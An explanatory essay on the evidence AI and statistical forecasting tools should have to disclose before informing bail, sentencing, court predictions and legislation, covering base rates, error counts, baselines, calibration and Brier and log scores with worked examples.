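# What AI-generated forecasts should have to show before they inform laws and court rulings

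## What counts as a forecast and how it reaches a binding decision

Courts, legislatures and government agencies routinely act on predictions. When setting bail, a judge estimates whether the defendant will return for trial. A legislature voting on a tax cut uses an estimate of how much revenue the government will lose. Computer models now supply some of these predictions, from risk scores for reoffending to probabilities that a language model assigns to world events after searching the news. The predictions inform binding public decisions: statutes, regulations, judgments, sentences, bail orders and similar acts that people must obey.

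A forecast gives a probability or a predicted value for an outcome that nobody yet knows. "There is a 20% chance that this defendant will miss a hearing" is a forecast. To check it later, people need to know exactly what counts as the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable tests for language-model forecasters, therefore gives the model the exact event, the source that will settle it, the date it will be settled, and the date the model must treat as the present.

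Tools used in court need the same precision, and their labels can mislead. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that US courts use at bail hearings. One of the three outcomes it forecasts is "new criminal arrest". APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the initiative that supports the tool, defines this as any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. A judge who reads this score as the chance that the defendant will commit a crime, rather than be arrested, is misreading it.

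### People, events and policies

The PSA makes forecasts about one person. Other forecasts are about an event. For example, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a commercial language-model forecaster gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Still others are about the effect of a policy, such as an estimate of what a bill would cost by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budgets for the US Congress.

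These forecasts differ in how anyone could find out that they were bad. Forecasts about people come in thousands, so an analyst can gather all the defendants with the same score and count how many missed a hearing. A forecast of a single event is harder to check. If infections do halve by 2040, the 7% may still have been reasonable, and only a long run of such forecasts would show whether it was. Policy estimates are harder still because they are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a given action is taken. Once Congress passes or rejects a bill, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten suggests simply asking an AI forecaster for the causal effect, but grants that there is no ironclad way to grade the answer afterwards.

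Bail has a milder version of the same problem. APPR reports that when the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013, it gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but researchers could use only about half of them. In the rest, the data were incomplete or the person had stayed in jail and so had no chance to skip a hearing. Usable records are probably scarcest for the people judges thought most dangerous.

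Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Harford, the economics writer, points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that people often make predictions to shape the future. The effect can also be unintended. If a model labels a neighbourhood high-crime, the police may send more patrols there and make more arrests, which then seem to confirm the model.

### What is not a forecast

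Engineers call almost any output of a model a "prediction". All algorithms are predictive in this loose sense, as Baker and Hobart (2025) accept in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges. But they also tell judges to ask whether a query seeks a judgment, a fact or a prediction, and the difference matters a great deal in court.

Whether the person in a video is the suspect was settled before anyone ran face recognition software. Most face recognition systems return a list of possible matches, none of which need be right, but other evidence can expose an error, such as an alibi, a fingerprint or a receipt from another city. A defendant has no equivalent evidence to rebut a forecast of flight, because on the day of the hearing the forecast has not yet proved right or wrong. The defendant can instead attack the method, its record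 and the facts that went into it, so a forecasting system's past performance has to count for a lot.

Scenarios are also related to forecasts but distinct from them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses scenarios constantly. The report of its *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) describes them as plausible accounts of how the future may develop from a consistent set of assumptions, "neither predictions nor forecasts". A legislator who treats the middle of three scenarios as the likely one and plans for it has made a forecast without the work needed to support it.

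The CBO's baseline falls somewhere between the two. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes it as a set of ten-year projections of the budget and the economy, which assume that current laws on spending and revenue will generally stay in place. Congress often changes those laws, so a baseline can miss the actual deficit by a wide margin and still have been a good conditional forecast. A fair test must first separate the effect of new laws from the effect of errors in economic forecasting.

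A forecast of the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing is different from a recommendation about what the judge should do. The PSA keeps the two separate. Each local court system that adopts it must first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore give the same person the same score but attach different conditions, and both can be using the tool properly. Evidence that the scores predict well doesn't show that either matrix is wise.

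### Three kinds of system

The oldest and simplest systems are points-based or regression tools. Researchers search past cases for facts that correlate with the outcome, give each fact a weight, and add up the weights. The PSA uses nine factors. Four of them produce the score for failure to appear: a pending charge at the time of arrest, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and a missed hearing before that. Their total becomes a score from 1 to 6. A separate sum for violent arrest determines whether a "violence flag" is present. A defence lawyer with the published table can redo the calculation by hand.

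That stops being true with machine-learning models trained on case records, where an algorithm finds the weights and combinations itself. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) describes an early example, which criminologists built for Philadelphia's probation department. The version then in use was a "random forest" that ran 12 predictors, including prior jail stays, ZIP code and years since the last serious offence, through 500 decision trees with about 8.74 million decision points. It classified each new probationer as high, moderate or low risk for the next two years. Nobody could check that calculation by hand, but the model did score people with the same data in the same way.

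More recent models also read the text of court files. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 2,533 criminal cases from one US city. The model uses clerks' notes, charges, bond amounts, prior cases and the defendant's demographics to estimate the probability of each of twenty possible events at the next proceeding, such as bond set, charges refused or a guilty plea. It largely predicts what the court and the lawyers will do, whereas earlier models mostly predicted one outcome, often something the defendant might do. Rosen and Culotta offer it as a tool for people who oversee courts, which seems the right use, because a judge who consulted it before setting bond would mainly learn what judges in that city tend to do.

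Language-model forecasters are newer and work quite differently. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which builds a mathematical model from tables of data, from judgmental forecasting, which weighs news articles, reports and past experience to reach a probability. The PSA and the Philadelphia model are statistical. A language-model forecaster attempts the judgmental kind, and can use facts that a table has no column for.

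In the system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several agents (copies of a language model that can run searches) research the same question separately. Each agent uses the results of one search to choose the next, then gives a probability and its reasoning. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements in the agents' reasoning, runs more searches to settle them and produces a single probability. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so a final statistical step moves this probability further away.

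These forecasting systems need several agents because single runs can give different answers to the same question. One run may miss a key article, and another may use the wrong base rate. Averaging the answers reduces this variation a good deal but doesn't eliminate it, which is odd for a tool used in court. The PSA always gives a defendant the same score on the same facts.

These systems are cheap. The 7% forecast on respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8. According to Harford, by October 2026 the best of them scored about level with elite human forecasters on one public test. Astral Codex Ten still describes their use by governments as something to hope for, but many places already use risk tools in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

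### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the value at or above which the system flags a case as "high risk" or an official treats it differently. The same probability can get different labels depending on the outcome being forecast. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* lists a 30% chance of violent reoffending as high and a 30% chance of any reoffending as medium.

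The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in counts, starting with the base rate, which is the share of cases in the relevant population in which the predicted event happens. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that, in records of arrests between 1990 and 2009 from 40 large US counties, 29.8% of defendants broke the terms of their release by committing another crime or failing to appear. At that base rate, 298 of 1,000 such defendants would break their terms and 702 would keep them. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags 350 of the 1,000.

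| | Broke release terms | Kept release terms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 170 (false positives) | 350 |
| Not flagged | 118 (false negatives) | 532 | 650 |
| Total | 298 | 702 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person whom the tool flagged and for whom the event did not happen. A false negative is a person whom it passed over and for whom the event did happen. The false positive rate is the share of flagged people among all those for whom the event did not happen, here 170 out of 702, or about 24%. (People often confuse this with the share of flagged people who turned out fine, which is 170 out of 350, or about 49%.)

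Suppose the court lowers the threshold so that the same tool flags 500 people, 230 of whom break their terms. False negatives fall by 50, from 118 to 68, and false positives rise by 100, from 170 to 270. The model is as good as before, and statistics cannot determine whether the new threshold is better.

Philadelphia's probation department had to answer this with a number. The researchers insisted that officials, not statisticians, decide how much worse one error was than the other, and the officials decided that a false negative was 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. With that ratio, the lower threshold is better for the invented bail tool. It avoids 50 false negatives, which are as bad as 130 false positives, and adds only 100 false positives. If the two errors were equally bad, the higher threshold would be better.

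If *p* is the probability that a person will break the terms, and a false negative is *c* times as harmful as a false positive, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from flagging the person and *c* × *p* from not flagging them. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 2.6, the threshold is about 28%, which is below the 29.8% base rate, so a court that adopted Philadelphia's ratio would flag the average defendant in those records. Philadelphia was deciding how closely to supervise people on probation, where a false positive does much less harm than a night in jail. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate.

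An agency can also base the threshold on its capacity. After weeks of looking at caseloads and staffing, the Philadelphia officials decided that about 15% of probationers should be classified as high risk. With more officers, they might have classified more people as high risk on the same facts.

### Three routes into a decision

The legal check on a forecast depends mostly on the door through which it enters.

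A prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit may put the forecast before a judge or jury as evidence, usually through an expert. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering the expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not to rest on reliable methods. But a judge need not make findings under the rule if nobody objects, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025). A proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same kind of test to machine-generated evidence, went back for further study in June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

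Most risk scores never face that test. Judges receive them in bail or sentencing reports, and Rule 1101(d), reprinted in *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, exempts sentencing, probation and bail decisions from the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege. State courts have their own rules. The Constitution still applies, above all its guarantees of due process and equal protection. Baker and Hobart list the questions this raises, such as whether defendants can meaningfully challenge a score when the developer withholds the source code, and note that little case law answers them. A forecast may therefore face a weaker test when a person's liberty depends on it than when two companies dispute lost profits.

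The last way a forecast reaches a binding decision is through the analysis behind a statute or regulation. CBO says its estimates of proposed laws' effects depend on many projections of economic and technical factors. Statutes set some rules for making the baseline, but no judge screens the forecast before members vote on the bill. Regulations get somewhat more scrutiny because people affected by a rule can often ask a court to review the agency's reasoning, though by then the agency has already used the forecast and issued the rule.

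The routes also differ in who can object to the forecast. At trial, the opposing party has a lawyer and a motive to challenge it. At a bail hearing, the defendant may have only minutes to respond to a number. A statute can bind millions of people who had no formal role when the committee read the estimate. Baker and Hobart think anyone who proposes using an algorithm in sentencing should have to demonstrate that it is valid and explain how it works. Rule 702 also puts the burden on the proponent. Whether the proponent should bear that burden for bail scores, for the estimates behind a bill and for a 7% forecast that a language model produced in five minutes is much less settled. For each of these, someone has to decide what must be shown about the forecast, who must show it and to whom, and who loses if nobody can.

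## Headline accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no predictions that turned out right, can mean little when the predicted event is rare, even though it is the obvious evidence to offer for a forecasting tool. Weather forecasters discovered this in 1884.

From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly twice a day. He classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next eight or sixteen hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

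| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult.

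Gilbert proposed a different measure, which subtracts the hits that luck alone would produce. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would have hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes. Finley had 28 hits, and on 123 occasions he forecast a tornado or one occurred, so his score is (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8), or about 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of quiet periods in which Finley raised a false alarm (2.6%) from the share of tornadoes he caught (55%), which gives 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.14 with one formula and 0.36 with another. He thought the second had no scientific value, but meteorologists still use it. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, reports the result as a 36% improvement over chance.

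The three critics produced four replacements for 96.6%, ranging from 0.14 to 0.52, for the same 2,803 forecasts. Gilbert and Doolittle also disagreed about what was wrong with the original. Doolittle thought the fallacy lay in averaging the success rates of two different kinds of prediction, and called Finley's percentage "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". A more sophisticated single number doesn't really fix the problem, because each formula assigns its own weights to the different errors. Anyone who has the four counts can choose those weights for themselves.

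The counts also show that Finley had skill. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, about fifteen times the base rate of 1.8%. The rule of never forecasting a tornado wins on accuracy only because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes that the rule would have missed, but he also gave 72 false alarms. His forecasts were therefore better than never forecasting a tornado if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Philadelphia's officials happened to choose the same ratio for probationers. Most people who live in tornado country would probably put the ratio for tornadoes much higher.

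### The same tool in two places

Sensitivity, called "recall" in machine learning, is the share of events that the tool flagged. For Finley, it was 28 out of 51, or 55%. Specificity is the share of non-events that the tool left unflagged, which equals one minus the false positive rate. His was 2,680 out of 2,752, or 97%. Positive predictive value, called "precision" in machine learning, is the share of flagged cases in which the event happened, which was 28% for Finley.

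A judge looking at a flagged defendant needs to know the tool's positive predictive value, which depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a hypothetical tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, and is used on 10,000 defendants in a place where 2% go on to offend. Suppose it is then used in a place where 30% do, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

| | 2% base rate | 30% base rate |
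| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and offend | 140 | 2,100 |
| Flagged and do not offend | 1,960 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged and offend | 60 | 900 |
| Not flagged and do not offend | 7,840 | 5,600 |
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 98.0% | 70.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.7% | 60.0% |

In the first location, the tool flags 2,100 people, of whom only 140 (6.7%) offend. A judge who hears that a tool with 80% accuracy has flagged the defendant may well think the chance of an offence is about 80%. In the second location, the tool is slightly less accurate, but a flagged person is nine times as likely to offend as one in the first, with a chance of about 60%.

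The flag is informative even at the 2% base rate. Flagged people have a 6.7% chance of offending, compared with 0.8% for people who aren't flagged. But 14 of every 15 flagged people would not have offended. Compared with flagging nobody, the tool avoids 140 misses and adds 1,960 false positives, so it does less harm only if a miss is more than 14 times as bad as a false positive.

The odds that a flagged person will offend are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the tool's sensitivity to its false positive rate. For this tool, that ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. A 2% base rate means odds of 1 to 49, which the flag raises to 3.5 to 49, or 1 to 14. A 30% base rate means odds of 3 to 7, which the flag raises to 10.5 to 7, or 3 to 2. The flag multiplies the odds by 3.5 in both cases, so the difference between the results comes from the base rates.

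Researchers often report a different summary, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scored higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. For a tool that gives only a yes or a no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.75 at both base rates.

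That stability helps researchers compare tools tested on different populations, but it also means that the AUC doesn't reveal the 1,960 people in the first column. The measure always compares one offender with one non-offender, however many there are of each. Judges instead assess one defendant at a time, from a population in which offenders may be very rare. For tools that give a range of scores, the AUC also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no court would use.

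The violence flag of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool described earlier, is easy to misread in this way. The tool reports the flag as present or absent, not as a probability, and arrests for violence during release are necessarily rarer than arrests of any kind. A judge who sees "present" can't tell whether 6% or 60% of such defendants are later arrested for violence. The judge should ask what share of flagged defendants in that court system were arrested for violence before their cases ended, and what the share was for defendants without the flag. At a base rate of 2%, a flag that caught 70% of the people later arrested for violence would have to flag fewer than about 1.4% of everyone else for a flagged defendant to be more likely than not to be arrested for violence.

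### Predicting what courts will decide

Predictions of court rulings are a good example of how researchers handle headline accuracy and base rates, because the outcomes are public and mostly fall into a few categories. Courts don't rely on these predictions, but they come with the same headline figures.

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) trained a random forest, the type of model Philadelphia used, to predict whether the US Supreme Court would reverse the decision under review. They ran it on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, training it for each term only on earlier terms. It was right 70.2% of the time.

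That accuracy is well above chance, but Katz and colleagues rightly say that few legal experts would guess at random. Lawyers' usual rule is to always guess "reverse", which would have been right in 63% of cases over the most recent 35 terms. The Court chooses most of its cases, and it tends to choose those in which the justices suspect a mistake. But only about 40% of decisions over the full two centuries were reversals, so the lawyers' rule would have done badly for much of that time. Katz and colleagues therefore added a rule that guesses whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms, and it was right 67.5% of the time.

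The model used about 1,500 columns of data and gained 2.7 points over a rule that anyone could apply by hand. Katz and colleagues had made this ten-term rule about as strong as it could be, because they chose ten terms after seeing which window worked best. Over the last century of the data, the gain was nearly five points. But under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model lost ground to both the ten-term rule and constant guesses of "reverse". A lawyer deciding in 2016 whether to rely on the model would have cared far more about that decade than about the nineteenth century.

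Blackman also ran FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people predict the Court's decisions. In a 2026 retrospective on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he says the algorithm's accuracy peaked at about 70%, while the best players reached up to 85%. Some of that gap must be luck, since these were the best of many players, chosen after the results were known.

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) reported 79% accuracy in predicting whether the Court had found a violation of the rights to a fair trial, to private life, or to freedom from torture and degrading treatment. The software used short sequences of words and clusters of related words from 584 cases. The researchers selected equal numbers of violations and non-violations for each right, so guessing would score 50%, a baseline that looked much easier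 to beat than the previous court's.

Balancing a sample like this makes it easier to see whether the text contains any signal, but it also removes the base rate. Suppose the software is right 79% of the time both in cases with a violation and in cases without one, and that 85% of real judgments find a violation (an invented figure). The software would still be 79% accurate on real cases, but always guessing "violation" would be 85% accurate.

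For a person considering an application to the Court, the relevant population includes applications rejected before a judgment on the merits. In 2015 the Court declared about 83,700 applications inadmissible or struck them out, and gave 891 judgments on the merits. The rejected cases are not in its public database, so the sample contained none of them, and the 79% accuracy figure does not cover the stage at which most applications fail.

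### Identifying an outcome and forecasting it

The European study had another problem, which a different baseline would not fix. Aletras and colleagues removed the part of each judgment that announces the result, but the Court wrote the rest, including the account of the facts, as part of the same judgment. A judge who has decided that there was no violation may describe the events a little differently from one who has found a violation.

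Aletras and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is limited, because the Court mostly takes its facts from the national courts and the parties seldom dispute them by that stage. They had no access to the applications and briefs, so they used the published text, which they describe as a sometimes crude proxy. A later experiment could test whether the proxy was good enough.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe a comparison on the same court, in which researchers trained models either on the facts as stated in final judgments or on the facts the Court published soon after receiving the application. The best model's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that reaches 1 when both are perfect, was 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier documents. Much of the models' apparent ability to predict the Court's decisions seems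 to have come from text the Court wrote after it had decided.

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, name three tasks that people had been mixing up. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result with the verdict removed, which is what Aletras and colleagues did. Outcome forecasting uses only information available before the court decided. The first can save researchers a lot of reading, and the second can reveal patterns in how judges write, but neither can help someone still waiting for a ruling.

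People were misled about how far the field had got partly because machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for any classification of unseen data. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions, and found that only 12 used data suitable for forecasting. Some of the others reported accuracies above 90%, including one that reached 99% for French courts. Of the suitable papers that trained models on text, only one got above 70%.

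### Forecasts made from the record before the ruling

More recent studies have used language models under stricter conditions. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract facts from every filing in 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. A separate statistical model then estimated, at each filing, the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Lera and colleagues left out the document recording the result and everything filed on or after its date. They trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%. When they compared a case with similar ones, they used only those that had ended before it began.

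The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test documents, while predicting "settlement" every time would have been right for 45%. That is a gain of 16 percentage points, but 61% is still far below 99%. A simpler version that used only basic facts, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, reached 58%. Adding the full text, similar cases and the histories of judges and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points.

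The 61% accuracy is also an average over very different forecasts. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty got such a forecast. When the probability was in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time. A litigant would want to know which kind of forecast they had been given, which the overall figure doesn't show.

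The study also shows that a model can miss most instances of the outcome for which its AUC is highest. Of the three outcomes, plaintiff wins had the highest AUC, at 0.81. Yet the model identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won, although 77% of its predictions of a plaintiff win were correct. For settlements, the AUC was lower, at 0.74, but the model identified 84% of the documents, and 57% of its settlement predictions were correct.

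Accuracy is higher at the Supreme Court, and so is the baseline. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned an open language model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it retrospectively on a term it had not trained on, the one that began in October 2024. The model's only inputs were the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument. It was right in 82% of 56 cases, compared with 76% for FantasySCOTUS players. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73%.

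Stiglitz reports the model's precision and recall, which are enough to work out the counts. The Court reversed in 41 cases and affirmed in 15. The model predicted "affirm" in nine cases and was right in seven of them. In the other 47 it predicted "reverse", as the simple rule does in every case. Its whole advantage over the rule therefore comes from the nine "affirm" predictions, which gained it seven correct answers and lost it two. A fair coin would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time. The model may well have skill, but the 82% accuracy figure suggests stronger evidence of it than seven correct predictions out of nine provide. Stiglitz himself urges caution about so small a sample.

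Stiglitz also ran the older Katz model on the same term. It scored 75%, but only 73% when he restricted it to facts known at oral argument, which is no better than always guessing "reverse". The restriction removes, among other things, the time the Court has spent on the case since argument. Katz and colleagues defend using that variable because an observer can see the delay before the ruling comes. Stiglitz thinks it can amount to leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the model during the test. Whether the variable is legitimate depends on when the user needs the forecast. A client who must decide on the day after argument whether to settle can't yet know how long the Court will take.

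Which forecaster is more accurate can also depend on whether votes or cases are counted. The human players predicted individual justices' votes better than Stiglitz's model, by 81% to 74%, but did worse than the model on cases. Feldman (2026), who analyses the Court's statistics, points out that a model can get most of the votes in a case right and still predict the wrong winner if it is wrong about the pivotal justices.

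In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose models (Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. They found that the usual metrics overstated these models' ability too. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up, and the models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then settled on narrow technical grounds. The natural baseline for votes may therefore be predicting that each justice will vote with their usual side, which is harder to beat than always guessing "reverse".

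### The minimum disclosure

Anyone who wants a yes-or-no forecast to influence a binding decision should at least have to disclose four counts from its test, at the threshold the court or agency will use: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can use these to calculate accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. They can also see how many cases were tested, which they can't tell from a percentage alone. For forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, as in civil litigation, the equivalent is a full table of predicted against actual results.

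The proponent should state the base rate for both the test sample and the people or cases to which the decision will apply. If the two rates differ, the positive predictive value from the test is the wrong one to quote. Stating both rates would have immediately shown that the European sample was balanced, and it would stop a vendor from quoting a 60% figure from a high-risk group in a courtroom where the right figure is 6.7%.

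The disclosure also needs to name a simple baseline and give its score on the same cases. The baseline should be a rule that someone could have followed when the forecasts were made. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton objected that Gilbert's measure took the frequency of events from the period under test instead of from earlier records. Lera and colleagues did the same when they chose "settlement" as their baseline because it was the most common outcome in the test set. Their choice made the comparison harder for their model, but a proponent who can choose the baseline after seeing the results can also choose a weak one. If an agency already uses a simple points system, the disclosure should also compare the new tool's score with that system's.

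A tool that is less accurate than its baseline may still be worth considering, as Finley's tornado forecasts were. Its proponent then has to state and defend how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For tornadoes, a ratio of 2.6 is easy to defend. For the hypothetical tool at a 2% base rate, the ratio is 14, and the false alarms are defendants who would not have offended.

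## Calibration and proper scoring rules

Counts of true and false positives and negatives describe a tool at only one threshold. A court that wants to choose its own threshold needs the tool's probabilities, and needs to know whether they match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a court adopts Philadelphia's ratio, which treats a false negative as 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, and therefore flags everyone with a stated probability of 28% or more. If only 15% of the people at 28% miss a hearing, the court is treating a false negative at that threshold as if it were 5.7 times as bad as a false positive, instead of the 2.6 it adopted.

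### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts.

Analysts usually plot a run of forecasts with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so that calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* has two versions of this chart. One has a dot for every percentage point, and the other reduces noise by pooling forecasts into five-point bins (1% to 5%, 6% to 10%, and so on). Larger dots represent more forecasts.

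Anyone who offers a calibration chart as evidence should include the number of forecasts behind each dot. Of twenty events forecast at 20%, four should happen on average, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see anywhere from one to seven about 95% of the time. A dot at 35%, meaning seven of the twenty events happened, could therefore reflect either bad calibration or chance.

A forecasting tool can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases. In the records from 40 large US counties, 29.8% of defendants broke the terms of their release. A tool that gave every defendant a probability of 29.8% would be perfectly calibrated on those records, but useless to a judge who has to tell one defendant from another.

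Calibrated forecasts also need sharpness, which is how far they move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness isn't useful by itself, since anybody can say 0% or 100%. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The economics writer Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, compares two imaginary betting markets on sports matches that can't end in a draw. One gives every team a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated. The other gives one team in every match a 100% chance and is wrong 1% of the time, so its calibration is slightly off. The second market is more useful, so a good measure of forecasts has to account for both calibration and how well they separate winners from losers.

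### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, across all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The logarithmic score, or log score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

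| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting the probability they believe. The proof for the Brier score is short, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed test for AI forecasters, give a version of it. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability *q* and states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it doesn't, and the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore

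*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states. The squared term is never negative, and is zero only when *p* = *q*. So only an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty, and overstating a probability by ten points adds the same expected penalty as understating it by ten. For the log score, the expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its derivative to zero gives *p* = *q* again.

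Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected error is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which equals *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). This is linear in *p*, so the error is smallest at *p* = 0 when *q* is below one half and at *p* = 1 when *q* is above it. A forecaster who believes a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a hearing expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 30%, but only 0.30 from reporting 0%. Developers who tuned a risk tool to minimise absolute error would therefore train it to report 0% or 100% for every defendant, and the judge would see 0% for this one instead of 30%.

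Trading profits have a similar defect. Some companies test AI forecasters by letting them bet, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit depends on the size and timing of the bets as well as the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite an experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on one exchange, while losses on another averaged 1.1%.

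### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that a Brier score splits into three parts. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives each of 1,000 defendants one of two probabilities of missing a hearing, and 300 of them miss it.

| Stated probability | Defendants | Missed a hearing | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| 60% | 400 | 210 | 52.5% |

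Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the cases, and it equals the score of a forecaster who predicts the base rate for everyone.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so despite the name, a high value is bad. Here it is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.15)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.525)², or 0.00375.

Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate. Here it equals 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.30)² + 0.4 × (0.525 − 0.30)² = 0.03375.

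The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which comes to 0.18. Averaging the 1,000 squared errors directly gives the same number. With more varied forecasts, analysts have to group similar probabilities, and the breakdown into these three terms becomes approximate.

The tool's poor calibration adds less than 0.004 to its Brier score. The tool scores as well as it does almost entirely because it separates a group with a 15% risk from one with a 52.5% risk. The developer could quickly fix the calibration by relabelling the groups 15% and 52.5%, but improving the resolution would require new information about the defendants. In Decker's example, the market that always gives a 50% probability has a perfect reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. The market that is wrong 1% of the time has a reliability of 0.0001, a resolution of 0.24 and a Brier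 score of 0.01.

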